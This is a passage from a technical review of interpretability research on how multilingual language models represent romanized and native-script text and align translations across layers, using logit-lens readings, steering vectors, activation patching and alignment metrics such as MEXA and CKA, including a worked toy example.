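The lens can't fully support the researchers' description of romanization as a bridge between language-neutral concepts and native script. A Latin syllable and a Devanagari character that stand for the same sound may have similar vectors in the output matrix, so a state moving toward one would also give the other a high score. "Flower" can outrank 花 in the middle layers for much the same reason, without being a step that the model needs. Testing this description would require removing the Latin fragments and checking whether the model became worse at producing the Hindi word, which the study didn't do.

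The study also compared translation into native script with translation into romanized text. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, words in native script began to appear in the lens at layer 40, and romanized words appeared one or two layers earlier. The gap was similar in the other models. Part of the gap could come from the scoring, which adds up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. A word in Latin letters probably has more such tokens in the vocabulary than the same word in Malayalam script, so its total may become noticeable at an earlier layer.

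### A direction and a few attention heads that set the script

*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) reports Latin fragments even when a model converts text between two non-Latin scripts. When Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", pieces of the romanized form "kaduva". Such fragments were more common here than in the earlier translation, repetition and fill-in-the-blank tasks. However, the task requires preserving a word's sound, so we would expect the model to represent pronunciation somehow, and Latin syllables may simply be the nearest tokens. The researchers treat these readings as evidence of what can be decoded, not of what causes the output.

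Their other experiments come closer to identifying causes. They used 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each in native script and in Latin letters, and averaged the hidden states over each sentence's tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe could barely tell the scripts apart better than chance in early layers but did so almost perfectly in late ones. The cosine similarity between the two versions of a sentence fell with depth.

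The early layers must contain information about script, because the two versions share almost no tokens and so begin from different embeddings. The probe's poor performance there may reflect how it was trained. In the two Aya-Expanse models, the probe did well at most depths, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. The late separation is easier to explain, because states there increasingly represent the next token, which is in a different script for each version.

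To change the script of the output, the researchers built a steering vector for each layer by subtracting the average state for native-script text from the average for romanized text. Adding these vectors at every layer steers the model towards Latin letters, and subtracting them steers it towards native script. Given a question in Devanagari about managing time better, the steered Llama-3.1-8B still answered in Hindi, but in Latin letters. Steering towards native script worked more reliably and at lower strengths than steering towards Latin.

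The researchers then averaged the Hindi and Arabic vectors and tried the result on other languages. In most cases it turned Russian, Greek, Thai, Chinese and other non-Latin output into Latin letters. In the opposite direction, Polish sometimes changed to Cyrillic, Indonesian to Thai script and French to Arabic script. The vector therefore seems to separate Latin from other scripts without specifying which of them to use, though a vector averaged from two scripts would be unlikely to specify one. In *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*, Shim, Choi and colleagues found a similar direction in models that transcribe speech.

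### Five attention heads for Devanagari

Gurgurov and colleagues next looked for the attention heads that set the script. They copied the output of one head at a time, at the last token of the prompt, from a run on a native-script prompt into a run on its romanized version. They measured the effect on a script margin:

m = log Σ exp(z_native) − log Σ exp(z_Latin)

The first sum covers the scores z of all tokens that begin with a native-script character, and the second covers those that begin with a Latin letter. A rise of 2 in m multiplies the odds of native script by about 7.

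Five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, stood out: one each in layers 20, 24 and 26, and two in layer 30. Most others had almost no effect. In the reverse direction, from romanized runs into native-script ones, the effects were several times smaller and spread over many heads.

The researchers then had the model answer 70 new prompts while they replaced the outputs of these five heads:

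| Output of the five heads replaced | Romanized Hindi prompts answered in Devanagari | Devanagari prompts answered in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| At the first generated token only | 36% | 4% |
| At every generated token | 100% | 77% |

Replacing the top two or three heads, or five random ones, at every token never produced Devanagari. So the signal is compact but has to continue throughout the answer.

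The five heads are enough to produce Devanagari, but the model can also produce it without them. When the researchers set the ten strongest heads to zero, 80% of the answers to native-script prompts stayed in native script. The other 20% switched to Latin script, and no answer to a romanized prompt switched to native script. Latin script seems to be the model's default.

The heads found using Hindi or Arabic also switched the script in most tests on Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese. In one example, the model answered a Russian request for a short poem with a poem in romanized Russian. Results were weaker in some larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B, probably because the function is spread over more than the ten heads tested.

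The interventions support the claim that Latin is the default script for output. This is narrower than Gurgurov and colleagues' conclusion that Latin script is a "privileged substrate" for how models represent the surface of language. The heads lie in the last 40% of the network, and replacing them changed the letters of an answer but mostly left its content coherent. Similarly, Qian and Scherrer could switch the early English signal in Gemma-3-4B separately from the content.

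### The same sentence in two scripts

For romanized input, the most direct evidence of shared meaning comes from patching. Saji and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B translate a word from Hindi into Italian, then copied the states at the end of the Hindi word into a prompt that translated a different word from Malayalam into Italian. They measured how probable the Hindi word's Italian translation became, once with the Hindi in Devanagari and once with it in Latin letters. The probability curves across layers were almost the same for the two scripts, with a KL divergence below 0.01. The result also held when they averaged the states over several Indian languages.

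Later layers can therefore get the same concept from either the romanized or the native-script version. But the states for the two versions may still differ, because two quite different vectors can lead to the same Italian word. The test also used simple, common words in prompts with five worked examples, which made the romanized words easier to recognize than they would be in an ordinary message.

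Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about sharing. They looked for units, meaning MLP neurons or sparse autoencoder features, that respond mainly to one or a few languages. They scored each neuron with the same kind of entropy measure that Harrasse and colleagues used, which is 0 for a neuron active in only one language. They discarded neurons that were seldom active and kept the 1% with the lowest scores. They then repeated the selection with romanized text and compared the two sets for each language by Jaccard similarity, the share of all selected units found in both.

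In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap for neurons peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16, and the overlap for sparse features was low at every layer. Romanized text also shared almost none of these units with English. Even removing the accent marks from romanized Hindi changed most of the selected units. Unstable selection can't explain all of this, because shuffling the words in each sentence left an overlap of about 0.6.

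Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used the same overlap measure and found much more sharing. The study used 30 Serbian sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, all written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. It compared all the sparse features active at the last token in five Gemma-3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Averaged over models and layers, the overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in the two scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts.

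| Pair of sentences | Overlap in Gemma-3-270M | Overlap in Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, both in Latin letters | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, two scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, two scripts | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Overlap grows more with model size than the top row shows, because the overlap between unrelated sentences falls as models get larger. If we adjust for this baseline as we did for cosine similarity, the overlap rises from about 0.14 in the smallest model to 0.56 in the largest.

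Karne also reports that changing the script alters the features less than rephrasing the sentence does. This holds for the three largest models but not for the two smallest. The study used only 30 sentences and no interventions, so it can't establish whether the models use the shared features.

### Why the two overlap figures differ

Most of the conflict probably comes from which units the studies counted. Suppose a Serbian sentence activates 100 features in each script. Seventy represent its meaning and are the same in both scripts, and the other 30 depend on the script. Counting all active features gives an overlap of 70 / 130, or 0.54. If a researcher studying the same model keeps only the features that are selective for a language, the 70 meaning features drop out, because they are also active for the same content in other languages. The overlap among the remaining features is 0.

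The low figure still suggests that these units mostly identify written forms of a language and not the language itself. If a model had a feature for "this is Hindi" that worked in any script, Verma and colleagues would have found it in both sets, but they rarely found such overlap. The figure doesn't suggest that the meanings are separate.

The selection method may also lower the overlap. The researchers romanized all the non-Latin languages before choosing units again. A neuron counts as selective for Hindi only in comparison with the other languages, so it could lose that status because Russian or Urdu had also been romanized, even if its response to Hindi stayed the same.

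The choice of languages matters as well. Serbian speakers use both scripts regularly, so a model has probably seen plenty of each. Verma and colleagues used an automatic converter for languages as different as Hindi, Japanese and Korean, and its spellings may not match those that people type. To rule out the possibility that the models simply failed to understand the converted text, they had them translate it into English and scored the results with BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning to a reference translation:

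| Source language | Llama-3-8B, native script | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, native script | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The models clearly understood romanized Russian, so its low overlap needs another explanation. For Japanese and Urdu, poor comprehension remains a likely one.

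The studies also differ in model size, since Verma and colleagues did most of their analysis on models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. They describe the separation of scripts as a lasting feature of the architecture, but the overall overlap they measured rose from about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B to about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. Karne found the same trend in Gemma, and neither study shows where it ends.

While Llama-3-8B processed Hindi, Verma and colleagues replaced the activity of selected neurons with their average activity on English text. Doing this to neurons selective only for native-script Hindi multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 7.7. Doing it to neurons selective for Hindi in both scripts multiplied perplexity by only 1.06. The researchers conclude that the neurons least affected by surface changes matter most for generation. Their experiment with shuffled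 words supports this, but in the script experiment the script-specific neurons mattered more, which makes sense if these neurons help the model keep writing in Devanagari.

A direct comparison would apply both counting methods to the same models, using Serbian and Hindi in spellings people actually use. If the explanation above is right, the overlap in both languages should be high for all active features and low for language-selective ones.

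### Whether romanized input helps in practice

Researchers have also romanized text deliberately to help models that learned mostly from English. The clearest benefit was shorter input, which is faster and cheaper to process. RomanSetu, a 2024 method for Indian languages, cut the number of tokens per word by a factor of two to four and matched native-script performance on a range of tasks, according to the summary in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026).

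That benefit depends on the tokenizer handling the native script badly. With the newer tokenizer for Indian languages described at the start, romanization adds tokens instead.

Even in older work, accuracy gains varied by task. *Exploring the Role of Transliteration in In-Context Learning for Low-resource Languages* (2024) gave models prompts in the original script, in Latin letters or in both. Romanization helped most with labelling individual words in a sentence.

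According to the survey by Jayakumar and colleagues, converting the script helps a model learn a less common language when it makes the language look more like a related one the model has already learned. Writing Uyghur in Latin letters brought it closer to Turkish and improved results. Doing the same to Mingrelian made results worse because it hid the language's connection to Georgian, which has its own script. The survey also warns that adding romanized text often makes random pairs of sentences, as well as translations, look more alike. Most of this research used models that label or translate text, and there is little on the generative models now in common use.

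Models can learn well from romanized text if they see enough of it. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) trained small text-reading models entirely on romanized text, and their scores averaged only 0.5 to 1.3% lower than those of models trained on native scripts. Scores for Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese were essentially unchanged. This suggests that Latin letters usually preserve enough information for such tasks. When a general model does badly on romanized text, limited or inconsistent training data is a likely cause.

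For recent large models, the most useful evidence is the study of Indian and Nepali health messages by Khullar and colleagues. Romanized messages made up 83% of the Hindi sample and 73% of the Telugu sample. Models were about twice as likely to label a non-emergency message "insufficient information" when it was romanized as when it was in native script (25.2% against 12.8%).

People who type in Latin letters might send different or vaguer messages, so the researchers also translated 453 English health prompts into each language in both scripts. With the same content, romanized versions still scored 5.4 points lower on average, and about 3 points lower with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

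They then converted the real romanized messages before the models saw them, using GPT-4o. The scores are weighted F1, in percent:

| Input | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages written in native script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanized messages | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanized messages translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Romanized messages converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Converting to native script worked best for both models, the opposite of what the older method recommended. The gain for GPT-4o is striking because GPT-4o did the conversion itself. It could evidently recover the native spelling, but it didn't make full use of that ability when it classified the romanized message directly.

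A sample output from Gurgurov and colleagues shows how a model can misread romanized text. When a Marathi request for a short story was written in Devanagari, Llama-3.1-8B began a tale about a little bird. When the same request was written in Latin letters, the model replied in romanized Hindi about a dish that needs only five or six ingredients. The Marathi word for "story" and the Hindi word for "meat" are spelled differently in Devanagari, but both can be written "gosht" in Latin letters.

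Users of recent models therefore have little reason to romanize text already in native script, and converting romanized text back can help. The models in the health study date from 2024 and 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since, but Anthropic's advice on Claude, mentioned at the start, supports the same conclusion.

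## Measuring how closely translations match at each layer

Karne's comparison of two scripts needed only 30 Serbian sentences. To compare many languages, researchers use a parallel corpus, in which every sentence is translated into every language covered. They usually choose FLORES-200, which pairs English sentences from Wikimedia sites with human-checked translations into 204 combinations of language and script.

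In most studies, researchers run the model on each sentence separately and save the hidden states after every layer. They reduce each sentence's states to a single vector, a step called pooling, and compare the vectors of two languages. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve of cross-lingual alignment, the degree to which translations have matching hidden states.

### Turning a sentence into one vector

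Translations seldom have the same number of tokens, so researchers can't compare them token by token. They can take the state at the last token or average the states of all tokens. A plain average gives full weight to the first tokens, which have seen almost nothing of the sentence. Many studies therefore use a position-weighted average:

e = Σ w_t h_t, with w_t = t / (1 + 2 + … + T)

Here h_t is the state at token t and T is the number of tokens. In a four-token sentence, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

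One problem with comparing translations at the last token is that this token may be the same in both languages for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) compared factual questions that all ended in a translation of "The answer is:". In Llama-2-7B the colon is usually a token of its own, so the last token's hidden states were already similar across languages in the early layers. Japanese and Chinese, which use a different colon character, were the exceptions.

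The last token's state is also used to predict the next token. In *MEXA*, Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024) tested weighted-average and last-token pooling on nine models and measured how well the resulting alignment scores correlated with accuracy on multilingual tests. With FLORES sentences, the correlation averaged 0.93 for both methods. With Bible verses, it was 0.88 for the weighted average and 0.77 for the last token. The researchers suspect that the models had memorized many verses, so the last state mostly encoded the next word of a familiar passage.

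*Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of pooling. One puts each sentence into an English prompt that asks for its meaning in one word. This method's score predicted accuracy well on a topic-sorting task, but that task also had English instructions, so the score may partly reflect how well a model combines English instructions with foreign text. The position-weighted average performed best most often, though not in every case.

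### Three measures and a worked example

Let x_i and y_i be the pooled states of sentence i in English and French at one layer, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages over all n sentences. Mean-centred cosine subtracts each language's average before comparing translations:

centred cosine = (1/n) Σ cos(x_i − x̄, y_i − ȳ)

Nearest-neighbour retrieval asks whether a sentence is closer to its own translation than to any other sentence:

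retrieval = share of sentences i for which cos(y_i, x_i) > cos(y_i, x_j) for every j ≠ i

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the two sets of sentences as wholes. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) gives it as

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The rows of X and Y are the centred states, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. According to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), rotating or uniformly stretching one set of states doesn't change the score.

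Suppose three English sentences have the states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the French states are the same plus (4, 0), which gives (5, 0), (4, 1) and (3, −1). These are the cosines:

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| French 2 | 0.97 | 0.24 | −0.86 |
| French 3 | 0.95 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Every French sentence is closest to English 1, so retrieval from French to English finds one of the three translations. Retrieval from English to French finds all three, because each English sentence is closest to its own translation.

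The English average is (0, 0) and the French average is (4, 0). Subtracting each language's average from its own states makes the two sets identical, so retrieval finds three out of three in both directions and the centred cosine is 1. For CKA, both XᵀX and YᵀX have the entries 2, 1, 1 and 2, whose squares sum to 10, so the score is 10 / (√10 × √10) = 1. A classifier can still separate the original states perfectly by language, since the first coordinate is above 2 in every French state and below 2 in every English one.

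Rotating the centred French states by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1), leaves CKA at 1, but retrieval then finds no translations.

The measures disagree because they test different properties. Raw retrieval tests whether the representations of translations match without adjustment, and centred measures test whether they match after a constant difference between the languages is removed. CKA tests whether the sentences form the same pattern in both languages, even if one pattern is rotated relative to the other. The classifier tests whether the language can still be identified from the representations. A model's later layers read fixed directions, so a CKA of 1 doesn't guarantee that they can treat French and English alike.

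Two languages can have highly similar representations, up to a rotation, without sharing a model. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that were each trained on a single language. After a rotation was fitted, retrieval of translations of English sentences was 98.1% accurate for French, 98.7% for Russian, 97.7% for Chinese and 92.2% for Arabic. Accuracy peaked at layers 6 to 8 of 12. Separate models evidently learn similar patterns, perhaps because people write about similar things in every language. Similarity between languages inside one model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses any of the same components to process them.

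### MEXA and the trouble with raw cosine

MEXA, the most widely used score of recent years, is a strict form of retrieval. A pair of translations passes only if its cosine similarity is higher than that of every mismatched pair involving either sentence. The score is the share of pairs that pass, which is one in three for the uncentred toy example.

Kargaran and colleagues used 100 FLORES sentences per language. If the cosines were random, each pair would pass with probability 1/199, and the chance of five or more of the 100 pairs passing would be 0.00016, so even a low score is unlikely to be due to luck.

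In Gemma-1-7B, MEXA's ranking-based scores had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy on Belebele, a reading test available in 122 language variants, compared with 0.77 for the average raw cosine of translations. Languages whose translations had high cosines with English also tended to have high cosines for unrelated sentences (a correlation of 0.92).

The shape of a raw similarity curve can also mislead. In the English–Finnish models of *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), the cosine similarity between translations rose quickly between layers 4 and 6, stayed high and fell sharply after layer 22. Finnish sentences paired with random English ones followed the same pattern, so the curve's shape alone doesn't show that the middle layers share meaning across languages. Other measures in the study do suggest sharing. On those measures,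 models trained with and without translated text reached similar peaks, so they show no benefit from including it.

### Where alignment rises, peaks and falls

Translations still match most closely in the middle layers when the measure takes account of unrelated sentences. In Llama-1-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Kargaran and colleagues found that MEXA scores were low in the first layers and rose towards the middle. In a two-dimensional map of Llama-3.1's states, the languages were separate at the input and at layer 32, but most of them mixed at layer 13. The languages that stayed separate at layer 13 had the least text on the web and the lowest MEXA scores.

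To narrow down what the middle layers share across languages, Wang and colleagues compared each question with questions in another language. In Llama-2-7B, similarity dropped around layer 9 for questions about different relations, such as a capital and an official language, and began to drop at layer 12 for questions about the same relation but different countries. Only translations of the same question stayed similar until layer 28. The model thus seems to first represent what is being asked and then the answer, in a form shared across languages, before its states shift towards the output.

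The depth at which alignment appears depends partly on the tokenizer. For *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models of about a billion parameters and 16 layers, each on one language or on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. The tokenizers all had 64,000 entries but covered 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages, so those covering fewer languages generally had more entries per language. For English and German, the MEXA score first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, and at layers 12, 11 and 10 with the 20-, 5- and 2-language tokenizers. Most of the gain came in layers 0 to 8, and alignment dropped at the final layer in all the models.

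This fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that words split into more fragments take more layers to rebuild. Chinese was an exception, with lower alignment under the two-language tokenizer than under the five-language one. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a fairly small set of characters already covers most written Chinese, so extra vocabulary entries help little.

Among languages with very little training text, those written in Latin letters tended to have higher MEXA scores, probably because tokenizers handle Latin letters better. But in both Llama models, Arabic in its own script was better aligned with English than romanized Arabic was, even though Llama-1 splits Arabic script almost into single characters. Alignment seems to depend more on whether the spelling is common in the training text than on whether the alphabet is.

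Larger and newer models generally score higher. These are MEXA scores averaged over 116 FLORES languages:

| Model | Average over all layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Increasing Llama-3.1 from 8 to 70 billion parameters made translations match much more closely at its best layer but hardly changed the average match over all layers. The gain from size is therefore concentrated in part of the network.

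### Alignment and accuracy across languages

Models do better on tests in languages that are better aligned with English. Across nine models, three tests and two parallel corpora, Kargaran and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.90 between a language's MEXA score and the model's accuracy in that language. Developers could use such scores to estimate how well a model handles a language that has no test.

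Al Ali and colleagues repeated the exercise on newer models, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B, with 44 languages and 27 versions of the alignment score. On Belebele the best version reached correlations between 0.70 and 0.97, depending on the model. These figures are somewhat flattering, because they come from picking the winner among 27 after seeing the results. The most frequent winner correlates each coordinate of the hidden state across translated sentences and averages the results:

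ANC = (1/d) Σ ρ_j, where ρ_j is the correlation between coordinate j in English and in the other language

Correlation ignores constant shifts, so ANC (average neuron-wise correlation) is 1 in the toy example even without centring.

These results don't establish that alignment causes accuracy. A language with more training text will probably have both closer alignment and higher accuracy, and the amount of training text varies greatly among the languages in these studies.

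The same caution applies to a finding about English as a pivot. Al Ali and colleagues had the models translate between all pairs of their languages and asked which alignment best predicted the quality. To compare across target languages, they scored a translation y of a sentence x by how much more probable x makes it:

PMI = log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ]

They then looked for the best weighted mix of three scores, which measure how well the source language aligns with English, English with the target, and the source directly with the target. The direct score received at most 12% of the weight, but 84 to 88% for seven pairs of closely related languages.

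Al Ali and colleagues take the main result as new evidence that models translate by way of English, but it could also arise if they don't. They found that a language's alignment with English correlates strongly with its alignment with the other languages. The two scores involving English may therefore be good measures of how well the model knows each language, and it needs to know both to translate between them. The result for related languages is based on 14 data points.

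### Testing alignment on single questions

Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, avoided the problem of training data by comparing questions within one language. They took questions that a model answered correctly in English and divided them into transfer successes, which it also answered correctly in the other language, and transfer failures, which it did not. If alignment matters, the successes should be better aligned than the failures.

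The questions came from Belebele, XStoryCloze (on how a story ends) and XCOPA (on causes and effects). The last two have two options per question. The researchers gave each question a score called DALI. In their example, the story "I am a cat" can end with "Meow!" or "Woof!". DALI is 1 if the English story with "Meow!" is closer to the French story with "Miaou!" than to the one with "Ouaf!", and the English story with "Woof!" is closer to the one with "Ouaf!" than to the one with "Miaou!".

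With only two endings, a question can pass by luck, so a stricter version also requires the two translations of each ending to be closer to each other than the two different endings are within one language. On Hindi stories at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, 92.9% of questions passed the simple test and 64.9% passed the strict one. A third score applies MEXA to the story or passage alone, with all the other passages as the alternatives.

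In Llama-3.1-8B, items the model got right were better aligned than items it got wrong in 30 of 33 combinations of language, test and score. The difference was statistically significant in 8 of the 33, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Most differences were a few percentage points, and the largest was 14.4 points, for German passages. Alignment is therefore related to success within a language too, but much more weakly than the correlations across languages suggest. Difficulty could still explain some of this relationship, since an oddly worded passage might be both hard to align and hard to answer questions about.

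Ravisankar and colleagues ran a causal test by using activation patching on the failures. They rewrote the questions so that the model answers with a letter, then copied the state at the last or second-to-last prompt token from the English run into the same layer of the failed run. A flip means the correct letter became the most probable one.

For 148 Belebele questions that the model failed in Italian, copying at the last token had little effect up to layer 15, then flipped more and more answers. It flipped nearly all of them by the final layer, which is expected because the model is then simply outputting its English answer. Copying at the second-to-last token had a sharply larger effect at layer 14, where it flipped 68.9% of answers. The effect disappeared in later layers, by which time the relevant information had already reached the last token.

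A copied state might carry only the letter of the correct answer, so as a control the researchers also copied states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. At layer 14, copying from the matching question flipped answers 41.2 percentage points more often than the control did. In the other languages, the matching question had a similar advantage in a few middle layers.

The control rules out the possibility that patching only copies the answer's letter, but it could still copy the answer's content. By the end of the prompt, the English run's state may already encode which option is right. Copying that state into the Italian run would then supply the answer, and the result wouldn't show that the Italian run failed because it represented the passage differently. Ravisankar and colleagues also copied states only from English runs. If states from a Spanish run that had answered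 correctly worked just as well, the benefit would come from copying a correct state rather than from resemblance to English. They tested patching on only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and only on multiple-choice questions.

### More alignment without more transfer

A cleaner way to test cause and effect is to change alignment during training and see whether performance follows. The experiment of von Rad and colleagues comes close to this, because only the tokenizer differed. They measured whether English training data helped the other language:

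transfer = (loss of one-language model − loss of two-language model) / loss of one-language model

Both models had seen the same amount of the language being tested, and a lower loss means better text prediction. Adding English improved prediction for French, left German roughly unchanged, and made Arabic and Chinese slightly worse. The languages ranked in the same order with all four tokenizers. Averaged over the four languages, transfer ranged from −0.19% to −0.69%, with no statistically significant difference between tokenizers, although alignment in the early and middle layers had risen substantially.

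The models with the two-language tokenizer stored more facts in common across languages than those with the 419-language tokenizer, although English text helped them no more. To measure this sharing, the researchers took facts that a model knew in both languages, switched off the 100 MLP neurons that mattered most for a fact in one language, and measured the damage in the other. They corrected for the damage done by another fact's neurons, then expressed the result as a share of the damage done by the language's own neurons. This share was 0.34 for French with the 419-language tokenizer and 0.56 with the two-language one. For Arabic, it was 0.10 and 0.33.

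Because the null result comes from only four language pairs, it doesn't rule out effects of up to about half a percentage point. It also concerns loss on running text, whereas Ravisankar and colleagues studied answers to questions. It is still a direct reason not to treat a higher alignment score as an improvement in itself.

### Language-specific states in larger models

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found that larger models lean more on states specific to each language. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. The models answered multiple-choice questions in many languages, and the researchers applied the logit lens to every fourth layer to compute

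r = log [ p(answer options in the question's language) / p(the same options in English) ]

In the middle layers, r was below zero in the smaller models, which means the lens favoured English. In Gemma-2-27B, it was above zero from layer 22 onwards. A map of the states was consistent with these results. In Gemma-2-9B, most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38. In the 27B model, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then separated into clusters.

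Lim and colleagues then asked whether this has a cost. They measured consistency by how similarly a model ranks the answer options when it gets the same question in two languages. The larger models were more accurate but gained little in consistency. Within a model, languages with a higher r tended to be less consistent with the others, as these correlations for Qwen 2.5 show:

| Model | Belebele | mMMLU (general knowledge) | mHellaSwag (common sense) |
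|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 7B | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 32B | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

On Belebele, which has by far the most languages, the link disappears in the largest model. The strong values for mHellaSwag come from only ten languages. The researchers suggest that large models have room to store and retrieve knowledge separately for each language, so keeping languages apart is less of a disadvantage for them.

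To test the connection, they built a steering vector for each language by averaging the difference between English states and that language's states over 50 parallel questions. Adding the vector in the middle layers made the small models more accurate and more consistent with English, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Steering helped larger models less. In Qwen-2.5-32B, on two of the three tests, it could make answers more consistent with English but less accurate.

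These results may be compatible with the higher MEXA scores of Llama-3.1-70B and the greater overlap of features that Karne and Lindsey and colleagues found in larger models, though they seem to clash. Retrieval depends on whether a translation is the closest candidate, so a state can move away from English as a whole and still be closer to its translation than to any other candidate. The lens measures closeness to particular words, and Bayazit and colleagues showed how much its results on language differ from those of other tools. Nobody seems to have applied both measures to the same models at several sizes.

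More alignment isn't always better. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) reviews several recent methods that improve multilingual performance by making hidden states more similar across languages, but notes that this may lose language- and culture-specific information. A question about when the school year starts should get a different answer in Japan than in the United States.

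### Right answers lost before the output

Good alignment in the middle layers doesn't help if the model then fails to output the answer. Wang and colleagues studied this by testing two older models on 2,619 facts, such as the capital of Canada, in 17 languages, using only the languages each model supports. For each question, they used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer across the layers, both in the question's language and in English.

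When Llama-2-7B answered correctly, both the English version of the answer and the version in the other language climbed the ranking from about layer 12. Around layer 28, the English version began to fall while the other kept rising. When the model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, the middle layers looked much the same as they did for correct answers, and the wrong answer overtook the right one only in the last layers. In Spanish, The Hague overtook Amsterdam as the model's answer for the capital of the Netherlands. In Chinese, Berlin overtook Bonn as its answer for the capital of West Germany.

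The wrong answers are related to the correct ones, not just garbled words. The Hague is the seat of the Dutch government, and Berlin is the capital of Germany today. This suggests that the late layers add knowledge of their own as well as translating.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues replaced the computation after layer 30 of Llama-2-7B with a linear function, h_final ≈ W h_30 + b, fitted for each language to questions the model had answered correctly. This shortcut raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1%. In BLOOM-560M, where the shortcut started at layer 21, accuracy rose from 43.2% to 51.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples reached 72.3% in Llama and 31.7% in BLOOM. The shortcut removed about a sixth of Llama's errors, so most of them have another cause or arise before layer 30. Part of the gain may also come from fitting the function to common answers, since the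 same 20 kinds of question were used for fitting and testing.

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, tried to measure how many failures arise this way. They had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. A word counted as solved if the lens showed a correct translation at some layer before the last, in any language except the source. They then calculated

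translation loss = (words solved in an earlier layer − words right at the end) / words wrong at the end

If a model solves 75 of 100 words but gets only 40 right at the end, the loss is 35 of the 60 wrong answers, or 58%. The loss was above 50% for 78% of the language pairs in Llama and 65% in Aya. It reached 91.1% for Spanish into Marathi in Llama. When the source was Telugu, Aya usually failed earlier, at interpreting the source word.

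The lens readings are also evidence on whether the models use English as a pivot. English made up 48.5% of the correct middle-layer answers in Llama and 30.7% in Aya, and most of the rest were in other well-resourced languages.

The measure probably overstates the loss. A word counts as solved if a correct translation appears even once, at any of several layers and in any of dozens of languages, but the final answer is checked only once, in one language. It must also match a list from Google Translate, which may lack valid synonyms in less common languages. Still, over 90% of the words with correct final answers had also appeared correctly in another language at an earlier layer, so the lens seems to detect a normal stage of the process.

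The reason for the loss is less clear. Llama may represent the meaning of a Spanish word but fail to translate it because it never learned the Marathi word, not because of an error between the middle layers and the output. Wang and colleagues' cases are different, because the model often ranked the right answer highly in both languages before a wrong one overtook it. More Marathi training text would be the natural way to fix a missing word, while a better path from the middle layers to the output might fix the other kind of error. On four language pairs, Llama-3.1-70B solved about as many words in its middle layers as the 8B model but got more of them right at the end, which could mean either that it had learned more words or that its final step works better.

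## What remains of the language and the spelling

A French sentence and its English translation can have very similar hidden states in the middle layers, and yet a simple probe can tell which is which. This is possible because a state consists of thousands of numbers, so meaning and language can lie along different directions. A common simplification writes the state of sentence s in language L, at a given layer, as a sum:

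h(s, L) = m(s) + c(L) + r(s, L)

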